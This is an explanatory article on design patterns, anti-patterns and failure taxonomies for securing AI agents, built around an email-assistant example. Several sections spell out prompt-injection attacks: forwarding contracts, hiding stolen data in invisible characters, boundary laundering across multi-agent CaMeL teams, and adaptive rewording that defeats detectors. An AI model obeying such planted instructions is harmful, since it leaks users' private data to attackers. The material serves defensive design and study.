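# Pattern languages and failure taxonomies in engineering AI agent safety

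## What design patterns, anti-patterns and failure taxonomies are

A design pattern is a named solution to a recurring design problem, recorded with the situation it suits, the competing demands it balances and its drawbacks. An anti-pattern is a named design that people often choose but that usually turns out badly. A failure taxonomy sorts the ways a system can fail into categories and defines each one. Patterns began in building architecture and reached software in the late 1980s, while systematic lists of failures developed in industries such as aerospace and car manufacturing. Engineers who build AI agents now borrow from both traditions and publish catalogues, meaning any collection of patterns, anti-patterns, risks or failure modes.

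An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file search or a mail server, and acting on the results. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) note in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* that the term can also mean any AI acting on someone's behalf, but they cover only systems that seek goals and make plans.

Suppose an office worker gives an AI assistant access to a mailbox and the company's files and asks it to deal with the morning's messages. The program around the model passes it the first message, in which a supplier asks for a copy of an invoice. The model responds with a search request, the program runs the search and returns a file, and the model drafts a reply and calls the send tool. The full record of such a run, with every message, tool call and result, is its trace. The assistant reads text written by strangers while it has access to private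 files and can send them elsewhere. If one message contains a line telling it to forward the latest contract to an outside address, and it complies, engineers call that prompt injection, which means that an agent wrongly obeys text in the material it reads as an instruction.

### The parts of a pattern entry

Pattern entries follow a fixed form. *Software Patterns* (Coplien, 1996) lists the common sections as name, intent, problem, context, forces, solution, sketch and resulting context. The context covers anything that would invalidate the pattern if it changed, such as the size of the system or the programming language. The forces are competing demands, a metaphor from building, where an arch balances gravity against the push of the walls beside it. The resulting context, which other authors call the consequences, records which demands the solution settled, which new problems it created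 and which patterns might come next.

Coplien considers the forces the most important part of the entry, because a designer who understands them knows why the problem is hard and can adapt the solution instead of copying it. One of his examples, by Gerard Meszaros, concerns an overloaded processor in a telephone system. The processor has to tell the devices that send it work when to hold back, but doing so uses scarce capacity, and a badly overloaded processor may be unable to send the message at all. These forces explain why the solution, which would otherwise seem needlessly indirect, has the processor send out credits while it has room. Each device's credits drain away over time, so a device that receives no new ones eventually holds back.

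The form carries over to agents almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe a pattern named Passive Goal Creator, which fits the email assistant well. The context is that users type a request to explain what they want. The problem is that the request may be too vague to act on. For example, "answer Dana about the contract" does not specify which Dana or which contract. Two demands compete, because users often cannot specify a goal precisely but still expect a quick response. The solution is to put a component between the dialogue box and the planner. This component adds material from memory (past conversations, files in progress, recently used tools) and passes an explicit goal to the planner. The entry lists ease of use among the benefits, and gives as the drawback that unclear input can still make the agent's later reasoning less certain. It ends with known uses in real systems.

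Those known uses matter because a pattern is supposed to record something that already works. In *Patterns and Software* (1998), an introduction to the vocabulary, Appleton describes a convention called the rule of three, under which a solution should have appeared in at least three systems before anyone calls it a pattern. Until then it is a "proto-pattern". The architect Christopher Alexander, from whom programmers took the idea of patterns, graded his. According to Coplien, each had zero, one or two stars, with two stars for those in which Alexander's group had most confidence because they had an empirical basis.

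### Why a pattern language is more than a list

*A Pattern Language* (Alexander, Ishikawa and colleagues, 1977) contains 253 patterns for towns, buildings and construction, arranged as a network. Each entry begins with a list of the larger patterns it helps to complete and ends with the smaller ones that complete it. A designer works from large to small, starting with regions and towns, then neighbourhoods and clusters of houses, then entrances, courtyards and the light inside a building. For a single project, the designer picks the relevant patterns and keeps them in roughly that order.

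These links, which a plain catalogue lacks, make the collection a pattern language, in which using one pattern leads to the choice of the next. In a passage Coplien quotes, Alexander says a good language is complete enough for a reader to picture the kind of building it produces, and for all the forces inside that building to be at rest with one another. Calling a collection a language is therefore a stronger claim than calling it a list, because the entries in a list may each be sound but work badly together.

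The pattern language that Coplien and colleagues at AT&T wrote for telephone switches shows how patterns link together. Its top-level pattern, Minimize Human Intervention, has the machine attempt every recovery itself and turn to a person only as a last resort, because operators cause a disproportionate share of failures in highly reliable systems. Smaller patterns help implement it. In Five Minutes of No Escalation Messages, the switch posts one notice when an overload begins and then stays quiet for five minutes, which keeps operators from panicking and acting rashly. That pattern depends on Riding Over Transients, in which the switch checks that a problem persists before reacting. Riding Over Transients can use Leaky Bucket Counters, which count faults within a sliding window of time.

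The same language contains People Know Best, a pattern that lets knowledgeable staff override the automatic controls. It conflicts directly with Minimize Human Intervention, as both entries point out. Someone working from a list without such links could easily adopt one pattern and never see the other. The designer of the email assistant faces much the same choice in deciding how often it should stop and ask before sending.

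### From buildings to software

Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham brought pattern languages into programming with *Using Pattern Languages for Object-Oriented Programs* (1987). Alexander wanted people to design the homes and offices they would occupy, and Beck and Cunningham argued that computer users should likewise write their own programs. They devised five patterns for designing windows in Smalltalk, an early object-oriented language (one that builds programs from units that combine data with the operations on it). Designers were meant to apply the patterns in order. Window Per Task came first and determined which windows would exist, the next two patterns divided each window into panes, and the last two defined the menus and actions inside a pane.

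Beck and Cunningham gave the five patterns to a team of application specialists who had no detailed knowledge of Smalltalk's interface machinery. They reported that after a day's practice the team could specify "very reasonable interfaces". The result is encouraging but anecdotal, since they describe no comparison group and were judging their own method. They had by then completed about ten patterns, and expected to finish a language of 100 to 150 for object-oriented programming as a whole.

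*Design Patterns* (Gamma, Helm and colleagues, 1994), the book that made patterns popular, collected 23 solutions from object-oriented software. A typical one, Mediator, is for programs that have become hard to change because many objects refer to one another. The designer moves their interaction into a single separate object. The consequences listed in the entry include looser coupling and centralized control. Coplien classes the book as a catalogue rather than a pattern language, because its patterns are not complete enough to generate all the programs in their domain, but he thought its timing was excellent. It sold 750 copies at the conference where it appeared, more than seven times the publisher's previous best for a technical title at such an event.

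Alexander had doubts about what programmers had made of his idea. In *The Origins of Pattern Theory, the Future of the Theory*, an address to an object-oriented programming conference, Alexander (1996) called the software pattern a useful format for exchanging "fragmentary, atomic, ideas about programming", while warning that he was an outsider to the field. He had seen little evidence that a set of software patterns, used together, would generate a coherent program. His own group had tested its draft languages for coherence by giving, say, a language for a university campus to other people and checking whether the campuses they generated with it were coherent. Many drafts contained good ideas but failed the test, because the resulting campuses included only fragments of a few of those ideas.

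His complaint is also relevant to agent catalogues, most of which arguably draw more on Gamma and colleagues than on Alexander. A safety pattern may work on its own but still leave a gap or cause a conflict when combined with another.

### What an anti-pattern adds

The C++ programmer Andrew Koenig introduced the term anti-pattern in print in 1995. In his definition, which Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary* reproduces, an anti-pattern is like a pattern but instead of a solution offers something that "looks superficially like a solution, but isn't one". The superficial appeal is essential because people don't need warnings about designs they would never choose.

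Koenig's definition doesn't include a way to repair the bad design. McCormick and Malveaux (1998) add one in *AntiPatterns*, a summary of the book they wrote with William Brown and Thomas Mowbray. Their template starts with an existing bad design, describes its symptoms, root causes and consequences, and ends with a "refactored solution", a way to restructure the system. In their example, Lava Flow, experimental code goes into production under deadline pressure and stays there until nobody can explain what it does or dares to remove it. The remedy is slow. Developers find out which components the system really uses, delete the suspected dead code, and avoid patching the resulting bugs until they understand them. The template also allows exceptions, such as Lava Flow in a throwaway research prototype.

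An anti-pattern entry for the email assistant might be called "One Key for Everything". The developer gives the agent the worker's full login because every task then works on the first try. The symptom is that an agent that only needs to answer supplier queries can also delete the payroll. The remedy is to give the agent a separate, narrow permission for each task, except in a demonstration on a dummy mailbox.

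Coplien, who wrote some of the first anti-patterns, distrusted them. They do not resolve the competing demands, and he considered them dangerous for teaching because students learn better from positive examples they can remember. He allowed that they might be good for diagnosis. This was a practitioner's opinion, not backed by a study. He also set a standard of evidence, quoted by Appleton, that applies to every kind of catalogue: one must show that good patterns are present in successful systems and absent from failed ones, and that the reverse is true of anti-patterns. The rule of three does not meet this standard because it counts only successes.

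### Fault, error and failure

Lists of failures need their own vocabulary because "fault", "error" and "failure" are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions in computing. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Failure modes are the different ways in which service can depart from correct service, and analysts rank them by severity.

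The email assistant can go through the whole chain. Its program gives the model the text of incoming mail alongside the worker's request, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. This weakness is a fault, which stays dormant while the mail is harmless. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault a vulnerability, because it lets something outside the system do harm. Then a hostile message arrives. In their terms, the message is an external fault and, because it is malicious, an attack. The model treats the planted line as an instruction and adds forwarding a contract to its plan. The altered plan is the error, and it is not yet visible outside the system. If the send tool refuses unknown addresses, the error does not lead to a failure, and many errors never do. If the tool sends the message, the assistant has failed. The chain can then start again in the larger system that contains the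 assistant, because a component's failure is a fault in that system.

Patterns can break this chain at different points. Keeping the text of strangers' mail away from the component that plans actions would remove the fault. Checking outgoing addresses leaves the fault in place but stops the error from becoming a failure. Avižienis and colleagues classify the first approach as fault removal and the second as fault tolerance.

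In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a system can also do exactly what its specification requires and still fail, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For example, an assistant told to answer every message will answer a fraudster. The scheme defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Someone who reads an agent's trace sees the failure and perhaps the error, but has to infer the fault. If an agent sends someone a contract they should not have, the cause may be a planted instruction or a search tool that returned the wrong file, and the last step of the trace can look the same in either case. Trying to reproduce the problem may not reveal the fault either. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when nobody can trigger it systematically, and a language model will produce many elusive faults because it can respond differently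 to the same message.

### Listing failures in advance: FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a procedure for finding failures before they happen. Hospitals took it over from aerospace and car manufacture in the early 1990s, and Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, who tested it in two English hospitals, set out the usual steps:

1. Choose a topic, usually a high-risk process.
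2. Assemble a team from several disciplines.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart, and identify what can fail, with causes and effects.
4. Score each failure and calculate its risk priority number.
5. Recommend actions that reduce or remove the risk, and decide how to measure the outcome.

The risk priority number is severity × probability × detectability, with each factor usually scored from 1 to 10. By convention, a high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

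For the email assistant, the flowchart would go from reading a message to finding a file, drafting a reply and sending it. Suppose the team considers two failures: writing curt replies, which happens often and does little harm, and attaching a confidential file, which is rare and serious. The scores below come from Shebl and colleagues, who use them to show how the number works.

| Failure | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Risk priority number |
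|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt reply | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Confidential file attached | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Curt reply, severity one point higher | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Confidential file, severity one point higher | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

The two failures tie, although few companies would regard them as equally urgent. Raising both severity scores by one point then puts the curt replies well ahead. Shebl and colleagues attribute this to the scales being ordinal. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. The thousand possible combinations of scores also yield only 120 different products. A team can use FMEA to walk through a process step by step without relying on this arithmetic, but FMEA's ranking of what to fix first depends on it.

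A failure taxonomy covers a whole class of systems, not just one process like an FMEA, so it lets a team start from other people's experience instead of from scratch. Microsoft published a list of machine learning failure modes in 2019, which it describes as one of the industry's earliest. In 2020 it worked with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations on the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of security failures in AI systems. The matrix has since grown into MITRE ATLAS, and Microsoft has added a taxonomy for agents.

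### Measuring whether two people agree

A taxonomy is only useful for counting failures if different people, reading the same trace, put it in the same category. The obvious measure is the percentage of traces on which two raters agree, and it can mislead badly when the failure is rare. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

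A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people read 100 traces from the email assistant and mark each one yes or no for the failure mode "obeyed an instruction planted in a message".

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **First rater: no** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

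The two raters agree on 5 + 85 = 90 of the 100 traces, so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of yes and no but assigned the labels at random. Both would say yes with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and no with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

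The figure is so much lower than 90% because almost all of the agreement is on traces where neither rater saw the failure. At least one rater saw it in 15 traces, and they agreed on only 5 of those. If the second rater had marked every trace "no" without reading it, the two would still have agreed on 90 traces out of 100, but kappa would have been 0. If the failure were more common, the same 90% agreement would give a higher kappa. For example, kappa would be 0.80 if both raters said yes on 45 traces, both said no on 45, and each alone said yes on 5 of the remaining 10.

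## The case for design patterns: building safety into an agent's structure

The email assistant follows a planted line because its model cannot reliably distinguish the worker's request from a stranger's text. A developer can try to fix this by training the model to resist such lines or by adding a filter to detect them. Pattern writers instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and they design the surrounding program so that a fooled model can do little harm.

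Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this assumption into a rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees. They cite computer vision, where images doctored to mislead classifiers remain an unsolved problem after more than a decade of research. So they ask which useful jobs an agent can do under tight restrictions.

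A filter can make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) notes that vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but says that in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker who fails can reword the message and send it again. If the component that reads strangers' mail never has the send tool, no wording can make it send anything.

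Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an automated attacker that rewords in this way. A language model writes a planted instruction, is told only whether it worked, and revises it over a few rounds. They tested ten defences on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated jobs such as banking and some of the material they read contains planted instructions. On an agent running the older model GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, had blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got through. Five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on that agent. Of those five, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls instead of screening what it reads, also withstood the adaptive attacks. This supports the structural approach, though Ma and colleagues also found that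 most defences either made the agent much less useful or were insecure.

Pattern writers also have a practical argument. Few people who build email assistants are security researchers, and a named structure with its drawbacks written down lets them use reasoning they could not have done themselves. The names can also spread quickly. Willison explained the patterns from Beurer-Kellner's group on his weblog in the same month the group published them, and he used the group's names for them.

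### The catalogue of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues drew the 18 patterns in their 2024 catalogue, which includes Passive Goal Creator, from a review of 57 studies, then searched company websites and documents for systems that already used them. Most of the patterns are meant to help agents reason well, which supports safety indirectly. One pair covers whether to query the model once for a whole plan, which takes less compute, or again at every step, which gives it more context. In three others, the agent itself, a different agent or a person reviews the plan. The catalogue also includes a decision diagram to help architects choose among the alternatives.

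The entry that deals most directly with hostile input is Multimodal Guardrails, so called because it covers audio and video as well as text.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent queries its underlying model to pursue it. |
| Problem | How can a developer keep adversarial input from influencing the model, and keep harmful output from reaching users and other components? |
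| Forces | Hostile input can affect the model's memory and all its later reasoning. False or offensive output can upset users and disrupt other components. The agent must also meet the standards of its industry and organisation. |
| Solution | A layer between the model and everything else checks messages in both directions. It passes valid ones and treats risky ones first, for example by removing personal details. Separate guardrails can cover separate channels, such as user input and calls to outside services. |
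| Benefits | Robustness, safety, conformity with standards, and easy adaptation to other models and agents. |
| Drawbacks | Collecting good data for the guardrails is expensive, and checking several media in real time takes computing power. Complex guardrails make the final output hard to explain. |
| Known uses | NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard, and Guardrails AI. |
| Related patterns | Proactive Goal Creator, which gathers audio and video that guardrails can process. One-Shot and Incremental Model Querying, whose inputs and outputs they manage. |

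A developer learns from this where to put the checks and roughly what drawbacks to expect. But the listed drawbacks don't include the chance that a guardrail misses an attack, which matters most for the email assistant. A guardrail can also block a harmless message. The three known uses satisfy the rule of three, but they only show that people ship guardrails. If a hostile message gets past the layer, the pattern doesn't limit what the model can do with its tools.

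### Six patterns against prompt injection

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that take powers away from the agent, restricting how untrusted text can affect what it does. The patterns differ in how much contact with that text they still allow the agent.

Action-Selector is the strictest pattern. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions. It never sees what those actions return, so the agent is immune to injections in third-party data. A shop's customer service bot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. The pattern gives up much of what makes a language model useful. For an assistant that finds and files documents on a computer, the developer would have to write most of the commands in advance, and the model could no longer search files by their meaning.

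Plan-Then-Execute lets the agent read tool results, but only after it has fixed its list of tool calls. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third step. This is a form of control-flow integrity, which in ordinary software confines a program to permitted sequences of operations. The planted instruction can still alter the body of the email, and a fixed plan is still unsafe if its tools can be misused. If a file assistant has committed to just a search command and a move command, an injection could get it to find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. The agent also cannot choose later steps based on earlier results, which some tasks require.

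In LLM Map-Reduce, isolated copies of a large language model (LLM) do the reading. To email this month's invoices to the accounts department, for example, the agent starts a separate model for each file, which answers only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A second stage collects the matching files and sends them. A file with malicious instructions can corrupt only the answer about itself, so at worst it is mistaken for an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by planting a fake one. This guarantee requires either answers too constrained to carry an instruction, such as a number or a yes, or a second stage that uses no language model and still works if one answer is wrong. The pattern does not suit tasks that cannot be split into small, separate questions.

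Willison proposed the general form of this idea, called Dual LLM, in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The orchestrator, which is ordinary software, stores the quarantined model's output in named variables. If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the privileged model sees only the variable's name and can have the orchestrator send a message to whatever the variable holds. An injected instruction therefore cannot make the privileged model call a tool, although it can falsify the variable's contents. However, the privileged model may have trouble forming a correct plan for data it cannot see.

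In Code-Then-Execute, the agent writes a complete program for the task, including any calls to quarantined models, before it touches the data. A program can express more than a fixed list of steps, such as a loop over any number of recipients. The pattern has the same guarantee as Plan-Then-Execute and the same weakness, since an injection can still change the content of a message the program sends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the loss of usefulness with an assistant that answers questions from a database. If only the generated code processes the query results, no model can judge whether they are enough to answer the question.

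Context-Minimization is for cases where the hostile text is in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request from the model's context before the model writes the reply. This removes the discount instruction, but it also removes any other details the query left out, which makes the reply less responsive.

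Beurer-Kellner and colleagues separately list good practices for every agent, such as running actions in a sandbox and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones. They advise against relying on confirmation alone, because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

### Two of the patterns in the email assistant

One of their ten case studies is an email and calendar assistant, and the analysis also applies to the case of the supplier who wants a copy of an invoice.

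Suppose the worker opens the supplier's message and tells the assistant to reply with whatever the sender asks for. Under Plan-Then-Execute, the assistant first commits to a plan to read the message, search the files for what it requests, draft an answer, and send it to the sender. If the message contains a line about forwarding the latest contract to an outside address, the attack fails because the plan has no step for that. But an attacker who poses as the supplier can get the contract without adding a step. Hidden text in the message can ask for the contract as well as the invoice, so the search finds both and the draft includes the contract in invisible characters. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the draft to the attacker.

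With Dual LLM, the quarantined model reads the message and writes the draft, and the privileged model sends the draft without looking at it. The pattern doesn't make the quarantined model any harder to fool, so anything that model can see may end up in the draft, as may new instructions aimed at the worker's colleagues or their own assistants. How much an attacker can steal depends on which files the orchestrator gives the quarantined model, so a developer can limit the loss by restricting them to the supplier's own folder.

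Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect neither pattern to make an email assistant much less useful, because strangers' messages should very rarely determine which actions it takes. That seems right for "reply to this email" but wrong for the office worker's original request to deal with the morning's messages. Nobody can write a specific plan for that request before reading the messages, because what needs doing depends on their contents. Ma and colleagues call such requests "action-open" and found that attacks succeeded much more often on them than on requests that named the action. They also point out that people typically delegate loosely. A developer could recover some of the lost usefulness by having a quarantined model sort each message into one of a few fixed types, with a fixed plan for each type, but that would make the assistant much more like the shop's customer service bot.

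### CaMeL: from a pattern to an enforced design

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) implements the Dual LLM and Code-Then-Execute patterns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The privileged model receives only the user's instruction and descriptions of the tools and environment, and writes a Python program from them. The quarantined model processes untrusted data when the program calls for it. The execution layer runs the program, tracks which data each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

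That record of origins addresses the leak that Plan-Then-Execute allows. If the draft to the supplier contains material from a private contract, a policy can block the send call because the supplier isn't allowed to read the contract, even though the plan includes sending a reply. The check is ordinary code, so clever wording in the message has no effect on it. Someone must still write the policies and decide who may read what.

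Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on MultiAgentDojo, their extension of AgentDojo to teams in which one agent hands subtasks to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL. They ran CaMeL without its security policies, so the whole drop came from separating the plan from the data. They report that in earlier evaluations on AgentDojo itself, CaMeL was substantially more secure than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, or restricting the set of available tools, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), a rival design based on fine-grained permissions, CaMeL was significantly slower than light defences that work on the prompt or filter the input.

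The 0.2% understates a structural problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents and told it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The attack succeeded without any agent departing from its own plan. The database agent fetched the records and the coordinating agent had them summarised. Both treated the records as data, so the planted instruction didn't change their plans. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model took the entire request as its user's instruction and wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

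They call this boundary laundering and argue that it is the normal case. Given a mild assumption about what the agents can do on request, any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data will violate control-flow integrity as a system, even if every agent satisfies it alone. This is a concrete example of Alexander's complaint about software patterns, that good pieces need not add up to a coherent whole. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced the attack rate to 0.0%, but also reduced the number of tasks completed, modestly for the strongest models.

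### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known anti-pattern for agents is the "lethal trifecta", Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Anyone who can place text in front of such an agent may be able to make it fetch the data and send it out. Willison does not call it an anti-pattern, but it fits Koenig's definition because each of the three abilities, all of which the email assistant has, looks like a useful feature.

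Between 2023 and 2025, Willison recorded attacks of this type on more than a dozen real products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. But vendors can't do that when users create the combination themselves by connecting separate tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into agents, encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and GitHub's official connector for it supplied the full trifecta by itself. It could read public issues that anyone can file, access private code repositories, and create pull requests that exposed their contents.

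Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) supplies the remedy that completes an anti-pattern entry. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes that send no data out, such as deleting files.

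Meta describes three ways an "Email-Bot" could comply. The bot can read mail only from trusted senders. It can run without private data, for instance in a test environment. Or it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. A test environment is no help for a real office mailbox, and an assistant that reads only trusted senders cannot answer new suppliers, so an office would have to rely on the limits on sending. Both limits have gaps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a rule allowing mail to colleagues without review would keep data inside the company, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. A person who reviews the draft will not see text hidden in non-printing characters.

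Meta concedes part of this, warning that users may confirm actions without checking them and that the rule supplements ordinary security principles without replacing them. It also limits its claim to the most severe consequences of prompt injection, which excludes an agent's own mistakes. A developer can apply the rule with only a list of the agent's tools, but that simplicity also makes it crude. The rule treats access to private data as all or nothing, whereas a CaMeL policy can let the invoice through and block the contract.

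### Attempts at a pattern language

Three works from 2026 try to organize agent patterns more systematically than a catalogue does. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) comes closest to Alexander's sense of a language. Yu starts from a diagram of the system's goals and looks for tasks that affect several qualities at once. A call to the language model, for example, affects security, cost, reliability and how well the operator can see what is happening. Each of the 12 patterns puts one such concern into an "aspect", a piece of code that a developer writes once and attaches to every function that needs it.

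The entries list prerequisites. Tool Scope Sandbox, which checks each tool call against lists of permitted folders, commands and internet domains, requires Authorization Guard because the system should establish who is asking before it decides what they may access. It also combines with Action Audit Trail, which logs any violation. Yu recommends a fixed order for the whole set, starting with identity, scope and injection checks, followed by limits on rate and spending, then monitoring and audit.

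To validate the language, Yu examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework of about 200 source files. It contained three separate implementations of rate limiting and three different ways of checking that a file path stays inside the permitted workspace, so someone fixing one check could easily miss the others. Yu then reconstructed the rate-limiting code for eight functions and replaced about 195 lines with eight one-line annotations. This is decent evidence of tidier code, and consistent path checks would plausibly close some security holes. But Yu did not test any attacks or count failures. One of the security patterns, Prompt Guard, scans input for known injection phrases, and attackers tend to get past this sort of defence by rewording, regardless of its place in the order.

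Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, offer 46 patterns in three tiers: 11 for simple task-running agents, 22 for agents that pursue goals adaptively, and 13 for "communities" of agents and people. They describe how patterns may build on one another, complement one another or serve as alternatives. They express the community patterns in an international standard for specifying distributed systems, using tokens that record who holds an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Software can then check whether a design keeps responsibility traceable. They validate their approach with a single case study, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, and set out to prove safety and authority properties for it. Such a proof can show that a design respects its stated rules, but not that those rules prevent the failures that occur in practice.

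Their template also has no section for consequences. The omission shows in the first entry, on ReAct, a widely used pattern in which an agent reasons, acts, observes the result and then decides what to do next. They praise ReAct for adapting to observations instead of following a rigid plan. Plan-Then-Execute, number 41 in the same catalogue, takes exactly that freedom away from an agent that reads strangers' mail. Yet the ReAct entry lists six related patterns and leaves out Plan-Then-Execute. The AT&T pattern language for telephone switches handled a similar conflict better by stating it in both entries.

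In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) criticise the catalogue of Liu's group for collecting features from existing systems without a theory of why the components interact as they do. They instead divide an agent into five subsystems, for reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents, and assign 12 patterns to problems that arise among them. The criticism has some merit, since a list built from the literature will have the literature's gaps. But the rule of three requires patterns to be collected from what people have already built, so one derived from a diagram does not yet qualify. Dao and colleagues say that the ideas behind many of their patterns are old and that they have mainly systematised them. As validation, they analyse ReAct on paper, identify weaknesses such as poor error recovery, and propose their own patterns as fixes. They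 built and measured nothing, and describe the framework as "primarily conceptual".

### The argument from independent reinvention

Several teams arriving at the same design independently might be a reason to trust it. Munirathinam (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond Pattern Matching* for a pattern called Tool-Result Boundary Gate, which inspects whatever a tool returns before the text enters the model's context, then blocks it, flags it or marks it as quoted material. By Munirathinam's count, four research groups published systems with this core idea between April and July 2026, but they had no common name for it. Munirathinam claims credit for "naming, not invention", and compares this to what Gamma and colleagues did for object-oriented programming.

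The four systems look less alike in Munirathinam's own survey of the field, earlier in the same paper. ClawGuard blocks outgoing tool calls that break rules the user has confirmed. DualView gives the model symbols in place of the original content. Prismata assigns trust levels to tools and limits what an agent can do with the less trusted ones. Token-Flow Firewall audits text as it passes from one agent to another. Only an abstract description covers all four, and a developer who built "the pattern" from that description could end up with any of four mechanisms that fail in different ways. The teams were probably not very independent either, since they worked within a few months of each other on a problem with well-known benchmarks and a shared literature. Munirathinam presents two further patterns and acknowledges that each has one known use, his own project, which makes them proto-patterns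 in Appleton's terms.

Even perfect convergence would show only that a design comes naturally to people facing a certain problem. The same is true of anti-patterns, which are bad designs that people keep choosing. The makers of the products on Willison's list repeatedly arrived at the lethal trifecta, and they outnumber the four teams behind the boundary gate, but nobody treats this as a reason to recommend the trifecta. Coplien's standard is stricter because it also takes into account the systems that fail. The comparison of agent teams with and without CaMeL is a small step towards meeting that standard, at least for one kind of failure.

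The boundary gate has so far had only small tests, with mixed results. Munirathinam tested a set of detectors like those the gate relies on, using 50 machine-generated business documents. They caught 22 of 30 planted instructions and raised false alarms on 2 of 20 harmless documents. In a separate test, one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after the attacker adapted to its word list. The full set of detectors stopped all 20 attempts in another adaptive attack. Munirathinam accepts that detectors cannot provide provable guarantees, and considers limiting what an agent can do the strongest protection available.

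## The case for taxonomies drawn from recorded failures

Coplien's standard of evidence calls for examining systems that failed, which pattern writers rarely do. Researchers who build failure taxonomies start by reading traces of runs that went wrong.

One argument for these taxonomies is that benchmarks usually reduce an agent's performance to a success rate. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, give the example of an agent that succeeds on 14% of a set of IT maintenance tasks. A developer cannot tell from that number whether the agent forgot what it had read, made up a command or never stopped, and each problem needs a different fix. Similarly, if new instructions raise an email assistant's success rate from 60% to 70%, they may have fixed the problem the developer had in mind, or fixed a different one and created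 a third. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, argue that developers should therefore count failures by type before and after a change.

Cemri and colleagues wanted the failure types to come from the traces, so they used grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers using this method build categories from their material instead of testing a list they drew up beforehand. Someone who writes a list without studying traces will tend to include the failures that are easy to imagine, such as a hijacked agent. Cemri and colleagues most often recorded a much duller failure, in which agents kept repeating steps.

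### Orthogonal Defect Classification

Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues at IBM had tried something similar with software bugs three decades earlier. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992), they wanted to use a product's bugs to work out which stage of its development had gone wrong. Their programmers recorded what each fix had changed, which they knew because they had just made it. The researchers didn't ask them where the bug had come from, because they regarded answers to that question as opinions.

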